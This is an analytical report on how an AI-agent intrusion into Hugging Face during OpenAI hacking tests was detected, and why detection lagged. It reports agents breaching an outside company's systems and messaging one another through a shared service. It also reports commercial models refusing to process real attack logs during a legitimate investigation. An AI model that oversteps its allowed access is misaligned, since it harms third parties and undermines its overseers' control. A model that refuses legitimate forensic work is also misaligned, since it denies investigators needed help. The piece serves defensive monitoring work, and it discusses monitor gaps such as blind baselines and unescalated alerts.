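| July 19 | A security tool reported "unusual identity-related API call activity" | OpenAI stopped the tests and found evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face the next day |

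The alert that led OpenAI to discover the intrusion into Hugging Face came on July 19, six days after the intrusion had ended. It concerned separate activity by other agents on OpenAI's own systems. Without that activity, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover the intrusion.

OpenAI doesn't say whether a departure from a learned baseline triggered this alert. The word "unusual" suggests a comparison with normal activity, but a fixed rule about which calls those accounts may make could produce the same alert. The July 5 alert followed an outage, which a simple availability check can detect.

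A baseline might not have helped much. Agents had been exchanging messages through the shared service since May 12, so a baseline built from June's logs would have included those messages as normal activity. Many workloads also used the same credential for the service, which would have made a profile of the credential hard to interpret. Network scanning is unsurprising in a hacking test, which may be why the June 27 alert did not seem serious enough to stop the run. If so, the monitor worked, and the mistake was letting the run continue after the alert.

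Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently. Its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) credits an anomaly-detection system that uses a language model to separate security signals from everyday noise. A combination of several signals exposed the attack. The disclosure doesn't say what the system treated as normal, so this detection isn't clear evidence for a learned baseline either.

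The company's later technical timeline was more critical, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Several security tools produced signals during the attack, but their severity was not raised as it should have been, and nobody understood the full attack while it was happening. Both accounts can be true if the signals were connected only late in the attack. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

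During its investigation, staff wanted language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the commercial models they tried first refused to process real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which they ran on their own machines. A test could have found this problem earlier, so an operator that relies on a model to read alerts should check in advance that the model will process logs from a real attack.

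OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something concerning. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This should prevent a repeat of the June decision, but any false alarm that takes too long to investigate will now stop legitimate work.

OpenAI has also expanded a monitor that reads the models' written reasoning as well as their actions. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI expanded the monitor after studying the incident, so the result has the same weakness as a test on familiar data. The company also gives no false-alarm rate, so we can't tell how many other alerts staff would have had to read that day.
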